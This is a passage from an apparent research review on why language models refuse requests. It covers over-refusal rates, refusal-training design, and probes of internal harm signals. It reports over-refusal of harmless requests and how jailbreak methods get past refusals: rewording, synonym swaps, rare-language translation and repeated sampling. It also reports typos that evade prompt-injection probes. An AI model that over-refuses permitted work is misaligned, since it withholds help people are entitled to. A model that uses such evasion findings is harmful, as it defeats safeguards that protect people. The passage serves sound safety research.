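| School mathematics problems | 0.0 / 95.8 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 30.4 / 0.0 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8 / 99.9 / 59.2 | 10.4 / 99.6 / 51.6 |
| **Attack success rate** | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7 / 1.4 / 8.0 | 90.7 / 0.5 / 4.9 |
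| HEx-PHI | 84.6 / 0.0 / 2.1 | 87.9 / 0.3 / 3.6 |

The matched examples led to much less over-refusal than a set almost ninety times as large, but also to a few more harmful answers. The paper says that the method reduced refusal of harmless requests "to below the baseline level", but in these results over-refusal was higher than before training on every test except mathematics for Qwen, where it stayed at zero. More than half of the OR-Bench-Hard requests were still refused.

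The mathematics results are also hard to explain by triggers. After training with the generic examples, Llama-3 refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. The training seems to have made it refuse almost anything, so the matched examples may have done better partly because they didn't cause this.

A smaller comparison is more convincing on this point because all its harmless examples came from the same remainders. Llama-3's refusal of ordinary chat questions rose from 21% to 55% when Xue and colleagues used versions with one element dropped, and to 60% with several dropped. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. How closely the harmless examples matched the harmful ones therefore made a large difference, but lower over-refusal again came with more harmful answers.

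All of these figures come from searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, which is not very accurate. On XSTest, a similar search found refusals in 48% of Llama 2's answers to harmless questions, while human readers found full or partial refusals in 60%. For GPT-4, the search found refusals in 13% of answers and human readers in 8%, partly because the search counted an answer about a dead hamster that began with the model saying it was sorry. Jordan found that such searches also miss some refusals and wrongly count others in newer models. These errors could explain the smaller differences in the table, but probably not those of 30 points or more.

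### How the training refusals are worded

Over-refusal also depends on the answers a model learns to give. Kim and Kim split each refusal in their training data into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason that followed it. They then trained the same model on different parts of these refusals, leaving the harmful requests unchanged. The table gives the percentage of requests Llama-3.1 8B answered.

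| Refusals in the training data | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement only | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Reason, then statement | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Reason only | 71 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80 | 4 | 5 |

Leaving out the stock statement nearly doubled the share of XSTest questions that the model answered and hardly changed how often it complied with harmful requests. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct did rise from 2% to 6%, which may matter to a developer. But on four collections of jailbreak-style requests, models trained on full refusals gave harmful answers 21% of the time on average, and models trained on reasons alone did so 20% of the time.

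Part of the problem seems to be that the model learns to repeat a fixed opening, whatever it says. When Kim and Kim began the reasons with "Thank you for asking!" instead of an apology, the model answered only 44% of XSTest questions. It answered 55% with 15 differently worded refusal statements instead of one standard form. A fixed opening is easy to learn, and the model may come to produce it in response to whatever cue is easiest to detect.

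Kim and Kim tested this more directly with five words, including "shoot" and "steal". They trained five versions of the model on the same 256 harmful requests, each time adding the stock statement only to answers where the request contained one chosen word. They then asked 50 harmless questions about each word. The version trained with the statement on "shoot" requests answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, while the other four versions answered 88% to 90%. On average over the five words, the targeted version answered about 11 percentage points fewer questions than the others did. (For "money" the difference was only 6 points, or three questions.)

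This is strong evidence that training can make a model refuse requests because they contain a particular word. All five versions were trained on the same harmful requests, so a difference in what they learned about harm is unlikely to explain the result. The effect was moderate, though, and for four of the five words, every version still answered most of the harmless questions.

### Pairs on either side of the boundary

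Another way to weaken a shortcut is to train on pairs of requests that share a subject but differ in whether the model should refuse. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried this with political persuasion, to get Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for manipulation or propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics.

In one run, training on refusals alone raised refusal of the targeted political requests from 9% to 85% and cut the average rate of unsafe answers on three general tests from 26% to 0.14%. It also raised refusal of XSTest's harmless questions from 2% to 74%, although the training had covered only politics. Without a test of harmless requests, the training would have looked like a great improvement in safety.

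The researchers then added about 5,000 harmless requests, each generated as a counterpart to a harmful request on the same subject. On 1,539 new pairs, refusal of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. Both requests in a pair had the same subject, so the model was evidently using more than the subject to decide.

However, the same procedure generated the training and test pairs, so the model may have learned some difference in style between the two kinds of request. The experiment also covered only one topic and one model. Pairs written by people on another subject would be a harder test, and so would the training against shortcuts that other researchers have tried in reasoning models.

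### Does over-refusal mean that a model misses the difference?

A model that refuses a harmless request may have misjudged it, but it may also refuse too readily. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to respond one way. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ is the share of harmless ones, then

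$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower $c$ means that the model refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this to 13 models, mainly using XSTest and HarmBench. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. More explicit instructions with a default for uncertain cases lowered $c$ from 0.51 to 0.36 but left $d'$ almost unchanged, at 2.36 and 2.41. Over-refusal can therefore rise without the model becoming any worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. (Three of the models, the most advanced, answered only about 30 XSTest questions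 each.)

By the same formulas, the paired examples in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment raised $d'$ from about 1.8 to 2.9 and $c$ from about −0.5 to 0.3. The model became less inclined to refuse, and its refusals matched the intended boundary between harmful and harmless requests more closely.

Even $d'$ describes only what a model does, and Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that it does not directly measure whether the model recognises harm. A model could represent the difference between two requests and still refuse both because they contain the same word.

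Llama 2's answers to XSTest suggest that something like this can happen. When Röttger and colleagues asked it about killing time at an airport, it first said that it could not suggest anything harmful or illegal, then listed ways to pass the time. It had evidently interpreted the question correctly, yet it began with a refusal. Removing its original system prompt also cut the share of harmless questions that it refused in full or in part from 60% to 30%. Deleting instructions is unlikely to have improved its understanding of the questions.

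Over-refusal is good evidence that surface features contribute to refusal, but it does not show that models fail to recognize harm. Testing for that failure requires a separate measure, such as the probes that some researchers have tested on XSTest. Kim and Kim's results make a pure failure of recognition unlikely for Llama-3.1. Changing the form of 256 refusals was enough to make the model explain how to blow up a balloon, but it can hardly have taught the model that doing so is safe.

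## Separating harm from alarming words

Some tests take alarming words out of harmful requests and others put them into harmless ones, but researchers have to vary both harm and wording in the same experiment to measure how much each contributes to refusal. A 2026 experiment that did this found that harm mattered more, but the models were small and the harmful and harmless requests also differed in other ways.

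### Four combinations of harm and wording

In most safety tests, harm and alarming words occur together, so a model that responded only to the words would score about the same as one that responded only to harm. A factorial design separates the two by testing harmful and harmless requests, each with and without alarming words. The table gives the percentage of requests that four hypothetical models would refuse.

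| Invented model | Harmful, with trigger words | Harmful, without trigger words | Harmless, with trigger words | Harmless, without trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to words | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Responds only to harm | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Responds to both | 95 | 70 | 30 | 5 |
| Refuses only if it finds both | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four models refuse 95% of harmful requests with trigger words and 5% of harmless requests without them. Comparing AdvBench with everyday questions would therefore show no difference between the models, which differ only in the two middle columns.

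For the model that responds to both harm and trigger words, harm raises the refusal rate by 65 percentage points and a trigger word raises it by 25, each regardless of whether the other is present. The model in the last row would do well on XSTest, because it answers harmless questions that sound alarming, and it would also do well on AdvBench. But an attacker could get past it by avoiding trigger words, so good scores on both kinds of test do not show that a model refuses based on meaning.

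Researchers often summarise such a table with logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_H H+\beta_W W.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of refusal, $H$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and $W$ is 1 if the request has a trigger word and 0 otherwise. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of refusal, so a coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$. For the invented model that responds to both, harm multiplies the odds by about 44 and a trigger word by about 8. The formula assumes that a trigger word multiplies the odds by the same factor for harmful and harmless requests, which is false for the model in the last row. Adding a term for the combination, $\beta_{HW}HW$, would show the difference.

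The design also depends on correct labels. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in a published test set. Answering only one of them would clearly break the developer's usage policy. Seven others were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered those nine would seem to have missed harm, even though the requests contained little of it.

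### An experiment on two small models

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the independent researcher Alex Kwon applied this design to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Kwon preregistered the experiment, fixing the list of trigger words and the labels before seeing any results. The list covered eight subjects, including weapons, drugs and fraud. Kwon took 120 requests for each combination from public datasets and counted refusals by searching the model's replies for typical refusal phrases.

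| Kind of request | Source | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | AdvBench | 100 |
| Harmful, without trigger words | AdvBench | 100 |
| Harmless, with trigger words | XSTest | 59 |
| Harmless, without trigger words | Alpaca | 8 |

In the regression, harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12) and trigger words by about 9 (coefficient 2.20). Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm, and that trigger words have a real but secondary effect.

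The figure of 167 should not be taken literally. The model refused every harmful request, so the odds of refusal are infinite and ordinary logistic regression has no finite best estimate for the effect of harm. The finite coefficient probably comes from a common version of the method that penalises large values. Such a penalty would also explain why the estimate of 9 for trigger words looks low, since going from 8% to 59% on the harmless requests multiplies the odds by about 17.

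A refusal rate of 100% also hides any effect of trigger words on harmful requests, because removing the words might have weakened the model's tendency to refuse without changing any outcome. Kwon therefore repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. This model refused 66% of harmful requests with trigger words, 59% of harmful requests without them, and 12% of harmless requests with them. Harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17, and trigger words multiplied them by about 1.7.

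Kwon treats the seven-point difference between the two harmful groups as real but small. But if each group again had 120 requests, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the true difference could be zero or nearly 20 points.

The strongest evidence that refusals depend on harm comes from comparing harmful requests that lack trigger words with harmless requests that contain them. One model refused 100% of the harmful requests and 59% of the harmless ones, and the other refused 59% and 12%. A model that only matched words would have refused the harmless requests more often.

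However, these groups differ in more than harm and vocabulary. All the harmful requests, and none of the harmless ones, came from AdvBench, whose items are short instructions in a similar style. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on it or on similar data. A model that had learned to refuse anything resembling AdvBench would produce the same two figures of 100%.

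Kwon answers that the conclusion rests on the comparison within AdvBench, which differences between datasets cannot affect. That comparison shows that Qwen2.5-1.5B did not need the listed words to refuse, but it does not show that the model was responding to harm, because both groups shared AdvBench's style as well as its harmful aims. XSTest's own harmful questions would have been a better comparison for its harmless ones, since the same researchers wrote both.

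The "clean" harmful requests contained no listed word, but the list left out some alarming words, such as "destroy", and the requests still stated plainly what the user meant to do. Kwon had to define trigger words differently for the harmless requests. Only 54 contained a listed word, so Kwon decided in advance to draw on all of XSTest's harmless questions, which sound alarming but may contain no listed word. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these two models did not depend on one list of words. It is weaker evidence about alarming language in general, and both models have fewer than two billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

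### The same word swap in harmful and harmless requests

*Which Words a Model Fears* avoids the difference between datasets by comparing each request with an edited version of itself. Synonym swaps lowered refusal of harmless requests by 3 to 28 percentage points. The same kind of swap in harmful requests that the models had refused lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points across all eight models. Wording therefore affected refusal of both harmless and harmful requests, much as in the invented model that responds to both harm and alarming words.

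Refusals of harmful requests fell by more than harmful answers rose. The judge model's harmfulness score increased by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the new answers may have contained little that was dangerous. Counting refusals alone would overstate how useful such a swap is to an attacker.

For a quarter of the harmful requests, the researchers found no synonym that kept the meaning without sounding harmful. In those cases, the alarming word is part of what makes the request harmful. Any set of harmful requests without alarming words will therefore over-represent harms that people can describe in mild language.

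### Why rewording has a much larger effect

Qwen2.5-1.5B answered none of the AdvBench requests that lacked Kwon's listed words, but rewording AdvBench requests made ten other models answer most of them. One of the ten, Qwen2.5 7B, is from the same family as the model Kwon tested, so differences between developers are unlikely to fully explain the conflicting results.

The two experiments removed different things. In *Intent Laundering*, the full paper on the rewording experiment, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tried to imply the harmful intent instead of stating it, and they moved each request to an invented setting. Kwon's "clean" requests lacked certain words but kept the real setting and the stated aim.

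Alarming words could account for a large part of the rewording effect, even though a single swap lowered refusal by at most 23 points on harmful requests. A request can contain several such words, and their effects may add up. For example, if each swap cut the odds of refusal to a third of their previous value, a request that a model refused 90% of the time would be refused 75% of the time after one swap, 50% after two and 25% after three.

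Karne found that plainer wording accounted for only about a fifth of the increase in answers, which suggests that hiding the aim mattered more. A better experiment would vary the wording and how openly a request states its aim separately. A gardener could state the aim in alarming words, by asking how to kill weeds, or in plain ones, by asking how to get rid of them. The gardener could also mention only that some unwanted plants are strangling the roses, or crowding them, and leave the model to infer the aim. Writing harmful requests in the same four ways would give eight groups, and researchers could then estimate the effects of harm, vocabulary and openness separately.

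### Controls for a stronger test

Even with a well-designed set of requests, a model might answer one version and refuse another for several other reasons. The first to rule out is that the new version asks for something milder or vaguer. To check this, people who have not seen the original should read the new version. Golchin and Wetter told their judge model to rate an answer as safer if it no longer served the original aim, but the judge already knew that aim. *Which Words a Model Fears* relied on judge models for this check and lists checks by people as the next step.

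A change may also make a model readier to answer anything, whether harmful or not. Applying it to harmless requests would reveal this. For example, *Which Words a Model Fears* reports that adding a word for a literary style lowered one model's refusal of harmful requests by 19 points, compared with adding a neutral word. The same words lowered its refusal of harmless requests by 30 points. This looks more like a general reduction in caution than a specific failure to detect harm. Words suggesting an educational or professional purpose had no reliable effect, although one would expect them to matter more to a model that weighed the user's purpose. (A single added word is admittedly weak evidence of purpose.)

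Whether a model understands the request matters most when the wording changes drastically, as with encodings, metaphors or rare languages. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data and sent them to three small open models. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while a judge model that assessed how specific and convincing the answers were counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

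A model that misunderstands a request has neither refused nor complied, so its response gives no evidence about whether it detected harm. Researchers can test whether the model is able to follow the request by asking harmless questions in the same form and checking whether it answers correctly. Without that check, they can mistake confusion for safety or for a successful jailbreak, depending on how they score the answers.

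Studies of new training methods need to test kinds of rewording that the training did not include. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used past-tense requests for both training and testing, and López-Ávila and colleagues wrote their training and test pairs by the same procedure, so in both studies the model may have learned only one more surface pattern. Training a model on past-tense requests and testing it on requests in verse, for example, would be a stricter test of whether it had learned anything more general.

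Giving the original and reworded requests the same number of attempts ensures that the reworded ones don't succeed more often just because they had more chances. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, without rewording them, and none succeeded. They then sent the same requests 100 times each at the software's default level of randomness, and the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them. In a rough manual review, the figure was 42%.

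Chouldechova and colleagues obtained a similar result with 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks. They sent each request to Llama 2 unchanged 50 times, with randomness set high, and achieved a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% with about as many attempts. This shows that a jailbreak tested with repeated attempts should be compared with the original request repeated just as often. It does not show that the jailbreak was useless, because different judges scored the two sets of results and many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful.

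Errors by the judge can produce a difference where none exists. If $\alpha$ is the true share of harmful answers, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, it reports rates of 46% and 60%.

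A judge's accuracy could differ between the original and reworded versions of a request, because an answer written as history or fiction may be harder to judge than a plain set of instructions. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Researchers should therefore compare each judge's ratings with human ratings separately for the two versions.

Finally, a signal inside a model may accompany refusal without causing it. *Which Words a Model Fears* tested for a causal effect by changing the signal directly and leaving the text alone. It first measured the average change that alarming words caused in each model's internal states. Adding one and a half times this change to the internal states for requests without the inserted words raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting it for requests with an inserted word removed between 41% and 92% of the extra refusals. Random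 changes of the same size raised refusal by at most 2 points.

This is strong evidence that the internal effect of alarming words helps cause refusal in these models, but not that refusal training created that effect. Kim and Kim come closer to showing that training did, because they changed the training, attaching the stock refusal only to examples with a chosen word. Neither experiment shows what part harm recognition plays. To test that, researchers would have to change how the model represents harm while keeping the words the same.

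### Which controls the main studies used

The table compares Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense study, Bisconti and colleagues' verse study, Golchin and Wetter's rewording, Kwon's experiment, and the word swaps in *Which Words a Model Fears*. It leaves out comprehension because models almost certainly understand ordinary English, and unseen changes because they matter mainly in studies of training.

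| Experiment | Check that the meaning stayed the same | Same change to harmless requests | Equal attempts | How answers were scored | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | No | No | For the first attempt | Two judge models and a phrase search | No |
| Verse | Category of harm only | No | Yes | Three judge models, with people for a sample | No |
| Rewording | By a judge that knew the aim | No | For the first rewording | One judge model, with people for a sample | No |
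| Kwon's four groups | Not needed, as nobody rewrote the requests | Yes, but from other datasets | Yes | Phrase search | No |
| Word swaps | By judge models | Yes | Yes | One judge model, checked against another | Yes |

The jailbreak studies are strongest on attempts and judges, which matter most for establishing how often an attack works, and weakest on the controls that help explain why. None of the three applied its rewording to harmless requests or asked people who had not seen the originals what the new versions meant. Later work has filled some of these gaps. Park and colleagues ran a causal test of the past tense by switching off parts of the model, and Karne ran guard models on each version of a request separately.

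The word-swap experiments have the most complete controls, and they provide evidence that wording has a real but moderate effect. But swapping words changes a request much less than rewriting it as verse or moving it to a new setting, and the researchers tested only open models, so these results cannot explain the larger effects in commercial models.

The missing harmless control would take little extra work, because all three jailbreak studies already used a language model to rewrite requests automatically. The researchers could have put a few hundred harmless requests through the same process, then counted refusals and checked how often their judges wrongly rated the answers harmful.

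## Whether internal signals of harm are only signals of wording

Many researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, to test whether the model has recognised harm. But a September 2025 study found that probes for harmful requests relied heavily on the requests' wording. If so, a probe's result might be weak evidence of whether the model has recognised harm. Later work suggests that much of the problem comes from how researchers train and test the probes.

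### How a probe works

As a model processes a request, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of up to several thousand numbers. To train a probe, researchers choose a layer and a token, usually the last one, because by then the model has processed the whole request. They record the numbers for a few hundred or more harmful and harmless requests, then fit a classifier that tells the two groups apart. The most common kind is a weighted sum,

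$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b,$$

where $x$ is the internal state, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The probe flags a request as harmful if $s(x)$ is above a cut-off, normally zero. Training sets only $w$ and $b$, and the model itself does not change.

High accuracy shows that the internal states contain something that separates the two groups, but it need not be harm. Suppose a model has one internal signal for harm, $H$, and another for alarming wording, $W$, each either 0 or 1, and that the wording signal is three times as strong. The probe's score is then

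$$s=aH+3bW.$$

If every harmful request in the training data has alarming wording and no harmless one does, $H$ and $W$ are always equal. The data can then determine the total $a+3b$ but not how much each signal contributes. Standard training methods tend to produce small weights. For a total of 1, the smallest weights are $a=0.1$ and $b=0.3$, so wording supplies 90% of the score.

With a cut-off of 0.5, this probe would classify all of its training data correctly. But it would flag a harmless request in alarming wording (score 0.9) and miss a harmful request without such wording (score 0.1), even though the model in this example represents harm without error.

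### The 2025 study

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer activations at the last token in three open models, Gemma-3 4B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The probes were more than 98% accurate on requests from the same datasets as the training data, but their accuracy fell by up to 99 percentage points on other datasets.

The large drops in accuracy were on datasets that contain only harmful requests, so the probes were mistaking harmful requests for harmless ones. For example, probes trained on the harmful requests in BeaverTails and the ordinary instructions in Alpaca flagged only 34% to 43% of AdvBench, even though the harmful aims of its requests are explicit. Accuracy on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, stayed between 79% and 95%.

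A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. Even probes on the first layer, where a model has hardly begun to combine words into meaning, were 94% to 98% accurate. Telling these datasets apart evidently takes little understanding, so a probe's high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it detects harm.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful terms in each request with harmless words of similar sound or form, such as "book" for "bomb", while keeping the sentence pattern. The probes still flagged most of these requests as harmful, correctly classifying only about 20% to 37% as harmless. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions in other sentence patterns, the share classified as harmless rose to between 83% and 100%.

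The swapped items are good evidence that sentence pattern strongly affected the probes. Some items may have been odd, since the swap instructions gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money", but odd items are unlikely to account for so many false flags. The recovery after rephrasing is harder to interpret, because a probe that classified anything in unfamiliar wording as harmless would also have scored well. The misses on new datasets suggest that these probes tended to do this. Rephrasing the harmful originals in the same way would show whether the probes could still detect harm in a new sentence pattern.

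The exact figures also need some caution, because Wang and colleagues withdrew the paper in November 2025, citing errors in the experimental procedure. They posted a new version in December and published the work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, with a fifth author and the same main conclusions.

### A probe with fewer false flags

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* at first seems to contradict these results. Kwon trained a probe on the internal states of Qwen2.5-1.5B to distinguish AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts, then tested it on XSTest. The probe wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless questions that sound alarming, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%. Kwon concludes that the probe detects harm rather than alarming vocabulary.

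Kwon also reports the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}})>s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big).$$

A probe's score is the chance that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Probes of this kind reached 0.996 on AdvBench and Alpaca, but Kwon's reached only 0.79 on XSTest.

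The probe also gave lower scores to unfamiliar phrasing. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.97 for AdvBench requests but only 0.49 for XSTest's harmful questions. That is just below the cut-off of 0.5, so the probe probably missed many of them. XSTest's harmless questions averaged 0.21. The probe may therefore have raised few false flags partly because it gives low scores to anything unlike AdvBench.

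Kwon tried to fix this by adding a second source of harmful requests to the training data. The average score for XSTest's harmful questions rose from 0.49 to 0.89, but the average for the harmless ones also rose, from 0.21 to 0.61, and the probe now wrongly flagged 64% of them. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.79 to 0.78, so the new probe mainly gave both kinds of question higher scores and ranked harmful ones above harmless ones about as well as before.

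Two probes can thus separate harmful from harmless questions about equally well and still wrongly flag 12% and 64% of the harmless ones. So the difference between Kwon's 12% and Wang and colleagues' 40% to 80% is poor evidence that Kwon's probe was better at detecting harm. Comparing the probes' AUCs on XSTest would be more informative.

Vocabulary may also explain part of the 0.79 AUC. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained a classifier on XSTest questions using only their text, and it reached 0.73 on unseen types of question. That classifier had the advantage of training on other XSTest questions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A text classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca would show how much of Kwon's 0.79 depends on the model's internal states.

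Kwon also has evidence that the probe does not simply detect trigger words. In the experiment that varied harm and trigger words separately, the probe gave harmful requests an average score of 0.98 whether or not they contained a listed trigger word. However, these harmful requests all came from AdvBench, which Kwon had also used to train the probe.

### Training data, layers and token positions

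Kwon read the last token, as did Wang and colleagues, so token position is unlikely to explain why their results differ. Kwon used a middle layer. Wang and colleagues mainly used the last layer, but their middle-layer probes also missed most of AdvBench. The remaining differences include the training data, the models and where the scores happened to fall relative to the cut-off.

Whether a probe detects harm can still depend on which token it reads. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, found that when probes missed a harmful request inside a longer prompt, the same probes often detected it at the request's own tokens. Flagging a prompt whenever any token scored highly did not solve the problem, because it also flagged every harmless XSTest question.

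The table compares how often the probes flagged harmless requests that sound alarming. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, so the figure for those probes comes from OR-Bench-Hard.

| Probe | Training data | Where it read | Alarming but harmless requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public harmful and harmless datasets | Last token, last layer | 40–80 |
| Kwon, first version | AdvBench and Alpaca | Last token, middle layer | 12 |
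| Kwon, second version | The same, with a second harmful source | Last token, middle layer | 64 |
| Doda | Plain harmful and harmless requests | Last token | 23–36 |
| Tsatsos | XSTest's harmful and harmless questions | Average of last eight tokens | 29–42 |

### Training on requests that share their wording

In the example with two signals, the probe relied on wording because harm and wording always occurred together. Training data in which they vary separately would force it to use harm. XSTest comes close, because its harmful questions reuse the alarming words of its harmless ones.

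Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest using four base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no refusal training. Each test used a type of question absent from the training data, together with its harmful counterparts. The probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 and beat the best text classifier, which reached 0.73, in every comparison. This is better evidence that internal states carry information about harm beyond individual words. It also suggests that much of this information exists before a model learns to refuse.

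The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on new data. On OR-Bench, where the task was to separate alarming but harmless requests from harmful ones, the probes' AUCs were 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the classifier. For Llama-3.1 8B the difference was only 0.03, which could be due to chance. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that looked alarming. Some of those flags may be defensible, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation rather than an independent judgement of harm. Tsatsos still concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a request looks.

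Tsatsos also found that cut-offs do not carry over between datasets. A cut-off that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful questions caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's harmful requests, because the OR-Bench requests scored lower overall. Lower scores may also partly explain why accuracy fell by up to 99 points in Wang and colleagues' tests. When a dataset contains only harmful requests, a general drop in scores can bring accuracy close to zero even if the probe would still rank those requests above harmless ones.

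Other results fit this explanation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested probes on datasets left out of their training and found that their performance varied between datasets. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the AUC in that study was 8 to 16 points lower than on familiar data. This loss is real but much smaller than the largest falls in accuracy suggest.

The clearest test of the training data comes from the related problem of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent will follow them instead of its user's request. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed that the usual test for probes that detect these attacks is easy to pass without looking inside the model. A classifier that used only text length and position in the conversation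 reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

They then kept the same type of classifier but added two kinds of harmless examples to the training data: the same conversations without the injected text, and harmless text in the format of an attack. The table gives median results for six open models, in per cent, on new tasks in applications that the training data covered.

| Test case | Flagged after standard training | Flagged with matched examples added |
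|---|---|---|
| Same conversation without the attack | 59 | 17 |
| Harmless text in the attack's format | 95 | 11 |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 81 | 33 |
| Attack in plain text | 97 | 96 |

The models did not change, so their internal states must already have contained the information needed to avoid most of these false flags, but the first probes had not learned to use it. In applications that the training data did not cover, false flags also fell, but the share of plain-text attacks detected dropped from 89% to 58%. Better training examples therefore removed some shortcuts but did not make the probe equally reliable in every application. Prompt injection also differs from harmfulness, so the same remedy may not work for harmful requests.

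*The Illusion of Intent* proposes a similar remedy for probes of malicious intent, training them on pairs of requests that share vocabulary but differ in purpose. In a small pilot, this training made the probes more reliable on such pairs. The paper also reports that the AUC of standard probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed, and cites this as evidence that the probes depended on surface cues. But a probe left with no useful information would have an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC below 0.10 means the probes almost always rated harmless requests as more malicious than harmful ones, so removing the words may have introduced a misleading new cue.

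### What a failed probe shows about the model

If a probe has learned to detect wording, then wording must have predicted harm in its training examples. The model may still represent harm, and a different probe might find that representation in the same internal states.

Wang and colleagues accept much of this. When they asked the same three models directly whether requests were harmful, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% correctly. They conclude that the models understand harm but the probes don't use that understanding. But the requests came from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, where a model that judged requests only by alarming words would probably also do well. Asking the models about the swapped items would be a much stronger test.

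Wang and colleagues also plotted the internal states and found that harmful requests and their swapped versions clustered together. They infer that sentence structure affects internal states more than meaning does. Such a plot shows only the few directions, out of thousands, in which the states vary most. A representation of harm could lie in a direction with less variation and not appear in the plot, even though a suitable probe could detect it and the model could use it.

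Typos can make a probe fail on text that the model still handles well. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi) found that about three common typos per message lowered one prompt injection probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points, at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages. The paper describes such typos as leaving the user's intent and the model's response essentially unchanged.

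The prompt researchers use before reading a model's internal state also affects how well probes work. David and Fomin added a short instruction after each request, asking the model to classify it. Across three open models, this raised the probes' AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about four points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain did not come from the labels' meaning. They do not claim that their probes detect harm itself, but their results show that a single failed probe does not settle what a model represents.

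To show that a model lacks a representation of harm, probes trained on matched examples would have to fail at several layers and token positions, and the model would have to misjudge the same requests when asked directly. Even then, the model might represent harm in a form that a probe that computes a weighted sum of activations would miss.

A successful probe can show that information about harm is available inside the model, but not that this information affects whether the model refuses.

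## Recognising harm without refusing

Researchers test whether a model uses the information about harm that a probe finds by changing the model's internal states and observing how its answers change. Such experiments on open models suggest that harm and refusal have partly separate signals, so a jailbreak can weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal in place. This would fit the behaviour of OpenAI's o1 models, which sometimes flagged a past-tense question as possibly harmful and then answered it.

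### Directions in a model's internal states

A direction is the difference between two averages. Researchers run two contrasting sets of requests, $D^+$ and $D^-$, through the model, record its internal state $h(x)$ at a chosen layer and token, and compute

$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x).$$

If $D^+$ contains harmful requests and $D^-$ harmless ones, $v$ points from the average harmless state to the average harmful one. Researchers can score a new request by how far its state lies along $v$, much as they would with a probe. They can also steer the model by replacing its state $h$ with $h+\alpha v$ as it runs. Like a probe, $v$ reflects every difference between the two sets, including wording.

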